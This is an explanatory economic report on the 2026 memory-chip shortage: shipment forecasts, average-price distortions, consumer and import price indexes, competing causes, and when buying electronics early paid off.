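Omdia, not Goldman, published the forecast of 245 million PCs in early 2026 and warned that the decline could reach 15% or more, according to ICTbusiness' *PC Shipments Forecast to Decline 12 Percent in 2026*. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) explained in *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* that IDC had cut its forecast from a 2.4% decline to an 11.3% decline. Gangwar (2026) reported IDC's latest figure in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

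| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Number of PCs | Average selling price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | IDC | −2.4% | – | – |
| 18 December 2025 | IDC, moderate scenario | −4.9% | – | +4–6% |
| 18 December 2025 | IDC, pessimistic scenario | −8.9% | – | +6–8% |
| January 2026 | Goldman Sachs | −5% | 271 million | – |
| Late February 2026 | IDC | −11.3% | 263 million | about +15% |
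| Early 2026 | Omdia | −12% | 245 million | – |
| After the first quarter of 2026 | IDC | −11.3% | 263 million | +18.3% |
| 2 December 2026 | IDC | −13.9% | 255 million | – |

The 15% is implied by IDC's forecast that revenue would rise 1.6% while shipments fell 11.3%.

The PC totals in this table are not comparable across firms, because each firm defines the market differently and estimates sales that companies don't disclose. For 2025, IDC counted about 297 million PCs and Omdia about 278 million, while Goldman's figures imply about 285 million. Omdia's forecast of 245 million was therefore slightly too optimistic in percentage terms by IDC's count, even though it is lower than IDC's 255 million. Goldman's forecast missed most of the percentage decline.

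Omdia also saw early on that shipments of cheap PCs would fall the most. It expected shipments of PCs under $500 to drop 28%, while those at $900 and above might grow slightly. It also forecast a 28% drop for Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that many schools buy, but only 5% for Apple's Macs. Omdia analyst Ben Yeh explained that PC makers short of memory would put it in their more profitable models first.

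Tablets held up somewhat better. IDC lowered its forecast for them from −7.6% in March to −8.6% after the first quarter. It thought memory made up a smaller share of their cost. Some buyers who couldn't find a cheap PC bought a tablet instead.

TrendForce cut its forecast for consoles much less. In November 2025 it expected 2026 shipments to fall 4.4%, compared with 3.5% before.

### Why shipments rose before they fell

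PC shipments grew by 3% in the first quarter of 2026, while memory prices nearly doubled. Makers hurried to build and deliver computers before their costs rose, and shops and companies ordered early to avoid higher prices. IDC had noticed phone and PC makers filling warehouses in December.

Shipments count devices that makers send to shops and distributors, so early orders can distort them even when the public buys at a steady rate. Suppose shops sell 100 laptops every quarter and normally order 100. Expecting a price rise, they order 130 in one quarter and 70 in the next. Shipments rise by 30% and then fall by almost half.

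IDC's figures show no sign that the shortage hurt PC shipments in the first quarter, when makers shipped 67.9 million, up from 65.9 million a year earlier. (IDC's commentary gives 65.6 million, but its table and growth rate support the higher number.) Shipments in the other three quarters would have to fall by about 19% for the full-year total to be 255 million.

Early shipping also exaggerates the annual decline, because a PC shipped in December instead of January raises the 2025 total and lowers the 2026 total. If makers moved 5 million PCs forward, the underlying fall was 10.7%, not 13.9%, but the actual number they moved is unknown. Some of the early purchases were real sales to people who needed a computer and will not need another for years.

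There is some evidence that phone customers were buying less. During China's Double 11 shopping festival in autumn 2026, phone sales to consumers fell 22% from a year earlier, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Warehouse stock doesn't affect that figure, but makers did have some unsold phones. Baburajan cited a TrendForce report that Samsung was reducing production after its flagship phones had piled up.

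### Why the average price overstates the rise

IDC's 28.7% does not mean that a typical phone costs 28.7% more. The average selling price is total revenue divided by the number of phones, so it rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no model's price changes. An invented market with two models shows this:

| | Price in both years | Sold in year 1 | Sold in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | $150 | 50 | 20 |
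| Expensive phone | $750 | 50 | 50 |
| Average price | | $450 | $579 |

The average rises by 29%, about as much as IDC's estimate for 2026, although nobody pays more for either phone.

Phone makers both raised prices and dropped cheap models. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. These phones' share of the market would fall from 42% to 19%. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) noted that a smaller share of cheap phones can raise the average price by itself.

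By a rough calculation, the loss of phones under $200 would account for more than half of the rise in average phone price that IDC forecasts. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025, and it forecasts $682 in 2027, a rise of 50%. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the rest must have averaged about $690 in 2025. Keeping both of those prices fixed and changing only the numbers sold gives an average of about $585 in 2027, a rise of 29%. Assuming $100 or $150 for the average cheap phone makes little difference.

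But this calculation gives too much weight to disappearing models. A phone that went from $190 to $210 left the cheap group because its price rose, and its buyers did pay more. A survey that follows individual models is the best check. Counterpoint's survey in September found that prices rose by an average of about 15% for phones already on sale, roughly half of IDC's figure for the year, and 25% for new phones compared with their predecessors.

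IDC expects phones to sell for an average of $736 in the last quarter of 2026, 42% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Comparing the $736 with the $586 average for all of 2026 would be misleading, because new iPhones always raise the average in the last quarter.

Like list prices, the average does not reflect cuts in memory and storage. Yeh warned that a shift towards more expensive PCs did not necessarily mean better machines.

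The average price also leaves out people who couldn't afford the new prices and kept an old phone or bought a used one, since they add nothing to revenue or units sold. IDC's December figures imply that the phone market shrank by 14% in units in 2026 but grew by about 11% in value because the remaining buyers spent more.

### Macquarie and Nomura on retail prices

In January 2026 two financial firms forecast how far consumer electronics prices would rise. Macquarie expected 10–20% and Nomura about 5%. List prices and surveys of individual models are a fairer test of these forecasts than average selling prices:

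| Product | Actual rise | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Phones already on sale, India | 21% | Macquarie |
| Phones already on sale, China | 10% | Macquarie |
| Phones already on sale, Europe | 7% | Nomura |
| Phones already on sale, United States | 5% | Nomura |
| New phones, worldwide | 25% | Macquarie, but too low |
| Several MacBooks and iPads | 17–25% | Macquarie |
| Switch 2, Japan | 20% | Macquarie |
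| Switch 2, United States | 11% | Macquarie |
| Switch 2, Europe | 6% | Nomura |
| LG C-series 65-inch OLED television | None | Nomura |

Macquarie's forecast was more accurate overall, especially for computers and new phones, though even the top of its range was sometimes too low for these. Nomura's figure was accurate for older phones in rich countries and for the Switch 2 in Europe.

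## Official price indexes and the other causes of higher prices

In January 2026, while executives were warning of price rises, computers cost American consumers about 1% less than in September 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*. The official figures rose later than the prices of memory kits, and by much less. They are still useful because an index compares the same product, or a close replacement, from month to month. Unlike an average selling price, it doesn't rise just because cheap models disappear.

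### Computers, phones and televisions in the US index

The US index for computers also covers tablets, printers, monitors, mice and smart speakers, some of which contain very little memory. Higher prices in 2026 were unusual. A version of the index for wage earners, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers*, fell by about 11% a year from January 2005 to January 2015 and by about 4% a year over the next decade.

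| Period | Change in the computer index for wage earners |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to June 2025 | +4.7% |
| June to December 2025 | −5.1% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | +3.4% |
| January to May 2026 | +3.2% |

The January increase was the largest in one month since April 2021, but the bureau doesn't seasonally adjust this series, so part of the increase was probably due to the end of holiday discounts. The index had also risen in each of the three previous Januaries, though by no more than 1.7%. By May 2026 it was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, whereas in a normal year it would have fallen by about 4%. Counterpoint Research noted that computer prices were rising year on year for only the second time in 15 years, the first being during the pandemic.

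The increases were larger in late summer. This table uses the main index, which covers all urban consumers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, published in November 2026.

| Product | August | September | October | Three months together | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and smart speakers | +3.8% | +1.4% | +0.5% | +5.8% | 0.32% |
| Smartphones | −1.7% | +0.4% | +1.4% | +0.1% | part of a 0.40% group |
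| Televisions | +1.4% | −1.9% | +3.3% | +2.8% | 0.11% |

Amazon's price rises of 21 August probably contributed to the figure in the first row, because the Echo Dot is a smart speaker. The smartphone figure comes from a small sample. Television prices vary too much for three months of data to establish a trend, but they had fallen by 4.8% in the year to January 2026, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that quoted the bureau's figures.

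Nobody can calculate an official 12-month change for October 2026, because a government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting prices in October 2025. For computers, the index rose by roughly 8% between September 2025 and October 2026, assuming prices didn't change in June and July 2026. Apple raised its prices on 25 June, so the true figure may be higher.

India's consumer price index shows a similar sequence, according to a summary by Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site and therefore a weak source. By May 2026, prices of laptops, PCs and tablets had risen for seven months in a row, and mobile phone prices for six. Prices of televisions, fridges and washing machines had risen for four months. Fridges and washing machines need little memory, so something else must also have been raising prices in India.

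### When less memory counts as a price rise

Suppose a maker keeps a laptop at $600 but cuts its memory from 16GB to 8GB. The price tag is the same, but the buyer gets less, so a price index should go up. Statisticians call this correction quality adjustment. One way to do it is to add the value of the missing part to the new price:

price change = (new price + value of what the maker removed) / old price − 1

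The measured price increase depends heavily on how the missing 8GB of memory is valued. Before the shortage, DRAM cost about $2 per gigabyte, so the missing memory was worth $16 and the index should rise 2.7%. At Counterpoint's blended price for summer 2026, about $15 per gigabyte, it was worth $120 and the index should rise 20%. Without any adjustment, the index shows no change. A statistical office that values memory at last year's price will therefore miss most of the increase.

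The same correction explains much of the long fall in the computer index. If a $600 laptop gains memory worth $40 and its price stays the same, the index falls by 6.7%. For years, makers sold better machines at about the same price. Once memory became expensive, the index could rise simply because those free improvements stopped.

Quality adjustment is harder for some products than for others. In *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) reported that the US index tracks identical items and replaces them only when they are no longer sold. They found that it makes no explicit quality adjustment for software, so a subscription that costs more because it now includes an AI assistant can count as a pure price rise.

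### Earlier signs in import and producer prices

Producer price indexes measure the prices manufacturers receive, and import price indexes measure the prices of goods entering a country. Both reflected the memory chip shortage before consumer price indexes did.

In the year to November 2025, US import prices for capital goods, which include computers and chips, rose the most since early 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* reported that the prices American manufacturers received for storage devices rose 8.8% in January 2026 alone. In February, import prices for capital goods rose the most since monthly records began in 1988, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) attributed partly to computers and semiconductors.

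Prices received by US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components were 26.0% higher in April than a year earlier, the largest rise in data going back to 1984, according to *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). Import prices for computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose another 11% between June and October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use)*.

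However, these indexes are a poor guide to laptop prices because they also include equipment for data centres. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *U.S. Import and Export Price Indexes* (2026), prices of imported computer and electronic products rose 8.0% in the year to June, but prices of imported durable consumer goods rose only 2.3%. Prices of imports from China, where factories assemble many consumer devices, rose 1.3%.

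The US producer price index also covers few memory chips, since the United States has less than 5% of the world's capacity for making them. South Korea has about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and 30% for flash, so Barbarino and colleagues used the South Korean producer price index instead. They reported that flash prices had more than doubled in a year.

### How much chips added to inflation

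Morgan Stanley forecast that the shortage would add 0.10 percentage points to US consumer price inflation in 2026, according to Axios' *Why "chipflation" is here to stay* (2026). The bank thought the index for PCs and smartphones could rise by 15 points. Computers and the group that contains phones made up 0.72% of the basket in the October index, so a 15% rise in their prices would add about 0.11 points to inflation, close to the bank's forecast.

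The actual effect by October was probably smaller. An 8% rise in the computer index adds less than 0.03 points to overall inflation, and smartphone prices hardly changed between July and October. Webull's *AI Memory Boom Is Causing 'Chipflation'* reported a higher estimate of 0.2–0.4% from JPMorgan economist Abiel Reinhart, along with his rule that each 10% rise in hardware costs adds about 0.1%. By that rule, his estimate requires hardware costs to rise by 20–40%, far more than consumer indexes had recorded.

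Morgan Stanley expected the direct effect on consumers to be limited, with more pressure on producer prices, company profits and the cost of cloud services, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Those costs may reach consumers later through other products, where they would be hard to trace back to memory.

#### The flash-drive mistake

One part of the US figures exaggerated the effect of memory prices on inflation. In the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, the inflation measure the Federal Reserve follows most closely, the category for computer software and accessories rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. That added two thirds of a percentage point to the annual rate of core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

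Barbarino and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve, found that a mismatch explains part of this. The PCE category covers software and data services, not hardware, but government statisticians calculate its price from a consumer price index that includes flash drives and blank discs. The researchers checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that prices had risen by about 70% since November. The category also has about 34 times as much weight in the core PCE index as in the core consumer price index, so a small error in its price has a larger effect on core PCE.

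Flash drives and discs accounted for between a tenth and slightly more than a quarter of the category's rise, depending on their weight in the borrowed index. They don't belong in the category, but they added roughly 0.07 to 0.2 percentage points to the annual rate of core inflation. Most of the rest of the category's rise came from software, so attributing the whole two thirds of a point to the memory shortage overstates its effect several times over. The distortion also faded as the consumer index for software and accessories fell by about 3% between July and October 2026.

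### Testing the other explanations

AI was not the only thing pushing up prices in 2026. Prices rose in many countries and generally rose more for products with more memory, which helps separate the possible causes. For example, the price of the 1TB iPhone Pro Max rose 19% and that of the cheapest version 8%, although the two phones are otherwise nearly the same.

| Possible cause | Would raise prices in many countries? | Would raise them more where there is more memory? |
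|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | Mostly no | No |
| Oil and freight | Yes | No |
| Weak yen | No, mainly in Japan | No |
| End of Windows 10 support | Yes | Only if PC demand was large enough to move memory prices |
| Retirement of older memory types | Yes | Only in products that use them |
| Panic buying of memory | Yes | Yes |
| Chipmakers' caution about expanding | Yes | Yes |
| Demand from AI data centres | Yes | Yes |

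#### US tariffs

Tariffs raised overall American prices more than memory did. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the tariffs introduced up to November 2025 had raised the prices of core goods by 3.1% by February 2026. A Minneapolis Fed review cites two estimates that tariffs added about 0.8 percentage points to a broad measure of inflation, at least twice JPMorgan's highest figure for memory.

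Tariffs probably explain why the computer index rose by 4.7% in the first half of 2025, before memory became scarce. The Federal Reserve found that the full effect of a tariff takes about seven months to reach consumers, so delayed tariff costs may also account for some of the rise in early 2026.

Tariffs can't account for the rise in US import prices, which exclude them. American tariffs also can't account for higher prices in India, where phones already on sale went up by an average of 21%, compared with 5% in the United States. If tariffs had been the main cause, prices should have risen more in the United States.

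#### Oil and freight

Import prices for all goods were 8% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) attributed the increase partly to war, which had disrupted oil supplies. An investment manager said freight costs had risen 25% in a year.

Fuel prices rose too late to explain the winter's increases in electronics prices. US import prices for fuel fell in January 2026 and rose steeply only from March. Higher freight costs should also affect televisions far more than phones or memory kits, because a television takes up much more space for its price. Yet LG did not change its television prices in March, and memory kits were by then several times more expensive.

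#### The yen and the dollar

A weak yen makes imported chips more expensive in Japan, but it can't explain most of the rise in memory prices in Akihabara. The price of a 32GB memory kit there rose to about 2.8 times its October level in under two months. For the exchange rate alone to cause that, the dollar would have had to rise from about ¥57 to the roughly ¥158 it cost at the end of that period, but the yen has never been as strong as ¥57 to the dollar.

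Exchange rates may help explain why price increases differed between countries. For example, Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 more in Japan, where the Japanese-language version had been unusually cheap in dollars.

Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) showed that US import prices rose in 2026 even as the dollar strengthened, which normally makes imports cheaper. The site cited an older estimate that about a third of a change in the dollar's value eventually reaches US import prices. Semiconductor import prices had nevertheless risen by about 39% since January.

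#### Windows 10 and older memory types

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave owners of older PCs a reason to replace them. This helps explain why PC shipments were stronger than expected at the end of that year, when memory contract prices were rising faster and faster. But PC shipments then fell, by 13.9% in 2026 according to IDC's latest estimate. Memory prices kept rising for a year after the burst of PC buying ended, so that buying can't account for the continued increase.

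The retirement of DDR4 better explains the higher prices of routers and other products that use older memory. The price of that memory rose much faster than the price of phone memory. DDR4's retirement is a weaker explanation for the price of DDR5, the current standard, which became more than five times as expensive. Chipmakers were also retiring DDR4 partly to make room for AI memory, so its retirement isn't entirely separate from AI demand.

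#### Panic buying

The hoarding in Akihabara and the duplicate orders to chipmakers suggest that fear of shortages made the shortage worse. Panic buying fits both tests in the table, but on its own it should produce a price spike and then a slump, because a company that buys six months of memory in advance needs less later. But DRAM contract prices had risen for more than a year by November 2026, although spot prices were weakening by then.

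AI companies were also anxious buyers. Axios quoted Morgan Stanley analysts who described a "Fear of Missing Procurement" among companies that kept spending despite higher prices. Some of what sellers counted as AI demand may therefore have been precautionary buying, but there are no public figures on how much.

### Did chipmakers hold back supply?

Critics can reasonably argue that chipmakers caused part of the shortage. The three largest cut production during the slump, were slow to build new factories afterwards, and profited from the shortage. Price data alone can't separate this explanation from AI demand, because a memory shortage with either cause would raise prices in every country, and most for the products that use the most memory.

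The chipmakers reply that they couldn't have expanded in time because new plants take years to build. Each company could also have reached the same cautious decision without any agreement, because all three had been through the same slump.

Stocks of unsold chips support part of this reply. DRAM suppliers still held at least three months' stock at the end of 2024, so the production cuts had not left the market short. The stronger criticism is that chipmakers should have started building more factories in 2023 and 2024, but they would have had to foresee data centres' demand for memory in late 2025.

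AI buyers made any shortage worse for other buyers because they were unusually willing to pay higher prices. Microsoft said in April 2026 that higher chip prices accounted for about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of spending that year, BNN Bloomberg reported. Ken Simonson, an economist for American building contractors, told Marketplace that data-centre developers accept price increases as long as a project stays on schedule.

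Suppose chipmakers produce 100 units of memory. Data centres want 60 and will pay any price, and other buyers want 50. The other buyers get only 40, which is 20% less than they want. If chipmakers had built capacity for 105 units, the other buyers would get 45 and their shortfall would be half as large. If data centres had wanted only 45 units, there would have been no shortage, even without the extra capacity.

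In this example, there would be no shortage without AI demand, but a small increase in supply would have made it much milder. Because the two causes multiply each other's effects, there is no correct way to divide the price rise into percentages for AI and chipmakers' caution.

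## Whether buying early was good advice

"Buy now" was good advice for some products and some buyers, but the people giving it often didn't specify which. An American who bought a Switch 2 in January 2026 paid $50 less than the list price from September onward. Someone who bought a television at full price that January probably paid too much, because sale discounts later in the year were far larger than any price increase due to memory.

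### Who told people to buy early

The advice to buy early began before January. A few days before Christmas 2025, Consumer Reports' *Best Holiday Deals on Laptops, Desktops, and Chromebooks* warned that shoppers might not see significant discounts again "for a little while". Avril Wu, a senior research vice president at TrendForce, had already bought an iPhone 17 when she said "if you want a device, you buy it now" in *Memory loss* (2025), a late-December radio report from Michigan Public.

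In January, an executive at a Japanese component supplier also advised people to buy immediately, according to ZeroHedge, quoting Nikkei. TrendForce omitted the remark from its summary of the same Nikkei report, so it may have been only a passing comment.

Product reviewers gave similar advice. TechRadar's *Trying to dodge the 2026 tech price hikes?* argued that readers already planning a major purchase should buy sooner. Tom's Guide's *Beat the RAM price crisis* called its list of laptop deals a "last chance". The personal-finance site Moneywise put "Buy it now" in the headline of *Need a computer?*.

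Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organisation, gave the most careful version of this advice. On 27 March, Gelling (2026) told readers in *Tech prices are about to spike* to buy now if they would need a replacement within 12 to 18 months. Gelling advised everyone else to look after their devices and try to make them last until at least 2028.

Most of these advisers had something to gain. Consumer Reports and Tom's Guide can earn a commission when readers buy through their links, though Consumer Reports says it spends the money on its nonprofit work. TrendForce sells market research, and a component supplier benefits when device makers sell more. Consumer NZ sells memberships and offered its members a list of products to buy, but its advice to keep an existing laptop doesn't benefit shops.

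### The break-even calculation

Buying early pays if the later price is higher by more than the cost of owning the device sooner:

saving = later price − early price − interest − ageing

The later price is what the buyer would pay, after any sale discount, for a device with the same memory and storage. Interest is what the money would have earned in the meantime. Ageing is the value a device loses before its owner needs it, as its warranty runs down and newer models appear.

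A buyer who paid $449.99 for the Switch 2 in January instead of $499.99 in September saved $50. Eight months' interest on $449.99 at 4% a year is $12, which reduces the saving to $38. A buyer who borrowed the money on a credit card at 20% would have paid $60 in interest, $10 more than the saving.

The table repeats the calculation for a laptop with a lot of storage and for a television. The laptop is the 1TB MacBook Pro, whose price Apple raised from $1,699 to $1,999 in June. The television is a hypothetical $1,000 set whose price rises by 4%, in line with the early increase in parts costs. Both calculations assume that the buyer purchases eight months early and that the device loses its value evenly over five years.

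| | Switch 2 | MacBook Pro, 1TB | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in list price | $50 | $300 | $40 |
| Interest | $12 | $45 | $27 |
| Saving if the buyer uses it at once | $38 | $255 | $13 |
| Ageing over eight months | $60 | $227 | $133 |
| Result if it stays in its box | −$22 | +$28 | −$120 |
| Later discount that cancels the $38, $255 or $13 saving | 7.6% | 12.7% | 1.3% |

Five years is a guess, and the case for buying early is stronger if a device holds its value longer. Rising second-hand prices also favor buying early, because an owner can sell an unused console for more. But under these assumptions, the list price must rise by about 3% to justify buying early if the buyer uses the device at once, and by 16% if the device sits unused.

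Forecasts from early 2026 ranged from below that 16% to above it. Jitesh Ubrani of IDC told Checkbook, an American consumer group, that he expected PCs, tablets and phones to cost 10–20% more by the end of the year. On that forecast, replacing a failing laptop early was sensible, but buying one to store for later was about as likely to lose money as to save it, even without counting possible sale discounts.

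Buying early could also secure a better machine. TechRadar found that the base versions of some mid-range and premium computers had gone from 32GB of memory and 1TB of storage to 16GB and 512GB, with no reduction in price. By the summer of 2026, the missing 16GB of DRAM alone was worth about $240, so someone who needed it gained much more by buying the older version than the difference in price.

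### What buyers paid in the November 2026 sales

Discounts on electronics were large in November. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported peak discounts of 24% on computers and 23% on televisions, and described Cyber Monday deals as slightly stronger than the year before. *Cyber Monday on track to set online spending record* (D'Innocenzio and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quoted an Adobe forecast that average electronics discounts would drop to about 9% in the ten days before Christmas.

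Average online prices for all goods were the same as in 2025 or 1–2% lower, according to the software company Salesforce. That average includes clothes and toys, so laptops could still have cost more than in 2025.

#### The Switch 2

Waiting until November was a mistake for someone who wanted only the console, but not for someone who also wanted *Mario Kart World*. Nintendo's sale announcement, reported in My Nintendo News' *US* (2026), listed no discount on the console alone, but offered it with the game and three months of online membership for $499.99. In *Black Friday*, Ganos (2026) also found $50 off the bundle at Amazon.

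| Date | Console alone | Console and *Mario Kart World* |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $450 | $500 |
| January 2026 | $450 | about $530, bought separately |
| August 2026 | $450 | $499 |
| September 2026 | $500 | about $550 |
| Late November 2026 | $500 | $500, with online membership |

The January figure is based on an assumed price of $80 for the game. Some shops may still have had the original bundle, which Nintendo planned to produce only until autumn 2025. The August figure is Amazon's price for a bundle with a choice of game (Kantra, 2026). The September figure follows from the $50 saving that Nintendo advertised in November. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo relaunches Mario Kart World Nintendo Switch 2 bundle* had confirmed that the bundle would return at a higher price.

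A January buyer who wanted both therefore paid about $30 more than a November buyer, but had ten more months to play. A January buyer who wanted only the console saved $35 after interest. Neither got a better price than someone who bought in August, because Nintendo announced the increase on 8 May, almost four months before it took effect.

#### Televisions

Television buyers did well to wait. *These TVs are selling for less than half price this Cyber Monday* (James, 2026) reported a 65-inch Samsung OLED and a 50-inch Toshiba selling for less than half their list price. TechRadar's *Black Friday TV deals are here* advertised record-low prices on LG's C6, whose 65-inch version had already sold for $1,200 below list price in September. Paying full price for that set early would have made sense only if memory had added more than $1,000 to its cost.

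These are the deals websites chose to promote, and an average television got a much smaller discount. But even a 5% discount would have cancelled the benefit of buying the example set early.

#### Laptops

Laptops are harder to judge, because shops calculated their discounts from higher list prices. Tom's Guide's *Early Black Friday laptop deals* advertised savings of up to $650. England (2026), in *Welcome to the RAMageddon Reset*, warned that most of the season's computing deals were "a minefield of fake inflated MSRPs" (manufacturers' suggested retail prices). England was trying to work out the real discounts, although Tom's Guide could earn commission on the deals it recommended (*Welcome to our 'RAMageddon Reset'*).

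A simple example separates the discount from the price. Suppose a laptop listed at $1,000 in 2025 goes up by 18%, like several MacBooks, and shops take 24% off in both years' November sales:

- November 2025 sale: $760
- January 2026, full price: $1,000
- November 2026, full price: $1,180
- November 2026 sale: $897

The January buyer pays less than anyone who pays full price later, but more than someone who waits for the sale. The best time to buy was during the 2025 sale, which favours the advice Consumer Reports gave in December 2025, when discounts were still available, over advice to pay full price a few weeks later. The MacBook Air with Apple's M4 chip was $250 off in November 2025, its lowest price up to then, according to Tom's Guide's *Best Black Friday laptop deals* (2025).

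Adobe's 24% was the peak discount across all computers, including cheap ones, and laptops with a lot of memory may have had smaller discounts. A shopper who found the 1TB MacBook Pro at 13% off in November would have done about as well as someone who bought it eight months earlier.

#### Memory kits

The case for buying early is clearest for memory itself. Moneywise reported that a 64GB stick rose from $250 in September 2025 to more than $1,000 in February 2026. By September 2026, 64GB kits averaged $1,300–1,400. The figures come from different surveys, but even a February buyer appears to have avoided an increase of around a third. Someone who waited might have caught a brief dip in March, but could not have counted on it.

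### Who could afford to wait

Someone whose laptop failed in January should have bought a new one whatever the forecasts, because waiting ten months for a sale meant going without a computer and risking a price rise. Buyers who expected to need a device later in the year could choose when to buy, and many had more time than the warnings implied. Ubrani told Checkbook early in 2026 that prices had changed little since December and that he expected larger increases in the second half. Apple, Amazon and Nintendo waited until late June or later to raise their American prices.

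Waiting for an official announcement worked with Nintendo but not with Apple or Amazon, which gave no advance notice. Their customers had to pay the new price unless another shop still charged the old one.

For phones, whether the advice was good depended on the exact model. Wu's iPhone 17 was a sensible purchase if she needed a phone, but Apple had not raised any iPhone prices by early September. Mike Howard of TechInsights estimated in the summer that Apple would need to charge $250–300 more to protect its margins, Eadicicco reported in *AI demand is jacking up prices for iPads, Nintendo Switches*. The cheapest iPhone 18 Pro models went up by only $100, but the 1TB Pro Max went up by $300, in line with his estimate.

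Buyers had less reason to hurry over earbuds and smartwatches, which need little memory. Even for a tablet, Eadicicco suggested checking whether a new model was due before paying the current price.

People with working devices had the least reason to buy early, but waiting was unlikely to get them a bargain soon. Howard thought that cheaper memory would take at least a year to reach shoppers. *Growth prospects good for secondary market as prices soar for new devices*, published by Mobile News in December 2026, included a forecast that average phone prices would rise another 16.4% in 2027. Part of that increase will come from cheap models disappearing, but the forecast gives no reason to expect prices to return to their 2025 level within a few months. Consumer NZ's advice to make a device last until 2028 was more realistic about how long the wait might be.

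### Did the warnings make things worse?

Rushed buying can worsen a shortage, as Mouse Computer's customers found in December 2025. If enough people follow advice to buy now, shops run out and order more from manufacturers, adding to the competition for memory when it is scarcest.

A finished laptop already contains its memory, and someone who buys one in January usually doesn't buy another in November, so early purchases mostly move demand from one month to another. They strain supply at a bad time but add little to the year's total demand, and one household replacing an old computer makes almost no difference. Buying spare memory kits to store or resell is harder to defend because it takes chips away from people who would use them.

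Warnings about price increases can also benefit sellers. The Shortcut's *Nintendo Switch 2* described Nintendo's summer bundle as a way to encourage purchases before the price went up. Nintendo profited from the deadline, but the deadline was real, and customers knew which product would cost more, by how much and when, so they could work out whether to buy early.

A "last chance" warning that gives no date is much less useful. On 25 November 2026, TechRadar's *Black Friday's Hardware Crisis* (2026) warned that the sales might be the last chance for a good deal on gaming hardware "for a very long time". This came 11 months after Consumer Reports' milder warning about laptops, and discounts had grown slightly in between, at least as a percentage of list prices. The warnings may have been sincere, and memory prices did keep rising, but a website that earns commission has a reason to present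 every sale as the last chance for a good deal.

### Repairs, refurbished devices and older models

Consumers could also buy a refurbished device instead of buying a new one immediately or waiting. Checkbook found a refurbished Galaxy S25 with 256GB of storage for $709 from Samsung, $150 less than a new one and about $190 less than a new S26 with the same storage. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, told Eadicicco that refurbished devices were mostly new items that customers had returned, and that many performed about as well as new ones. Eadicicco cautioned against phones several generations old, which might soon need replacing.

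Refurbished phones from 2023 or 2024 can have better specifications than new entry-level models, according to IDC research cited by Mobile News, a British trade publication whose readers include used-phone dealers. Computer Weekly's *Rising memory costs reshape smartphone economics* (2026) found in June that people were relying more on trade-ins and refurbished phones. Kasiya (2026), in *Refurbished MacBook Pros Are So Good They're Actually Causing Problems For Apple*, described a surge in sales of refurbished MacBooks. In *Phone prices are rising*, Udinmwen (2026) expected used phones to become more expensive as demand grew, which would reduce buyers' savings but raise trade-in values.

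Last year's model was often the better buy among new devices. By September 2026, prices had risen much less for phones already on sale than for new models. TechRadar recommended laptops built before the latest increases, and shops were discounting some of these to make room for new versions. But Gelling warned that shops might also raise prices on their 2025 stock.

Repairing an old device can postpone the purchase of a new one. Where to Repair's *Why Are Phones So Expensive Now?* (2026) called keeping an existing device the smartest choice, though the site is a directory of repair businesses. Repair can save money. Suppose a new phone costs $900 and lasts five years, or $15 a month. A $90 battery that keeps the old phone going for two more years postpones $360 of that cost. Even if the new phone costs $150 more by then, the owner is $120 better off. If the repair lasts only six months, the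 owner breaks even if the price of a new phone stays the same and loses money if it rises.

A PC with a spare memory slot lets its owner buy less memory now and add more later. *RAM prices are crazy high* (James, 2026) advised against settling for an 8GB laptop, and TechRadar recommended at least 16GB. At the price per gigabyte that shops were asking for 64GB desktop kits in September 2026, another 8GB would cost about $170. Waiting to add it saves money only if the owner can manage with 8GB until DRAM gets cheaper, and TrendForce did not expect that to happen in 2027.
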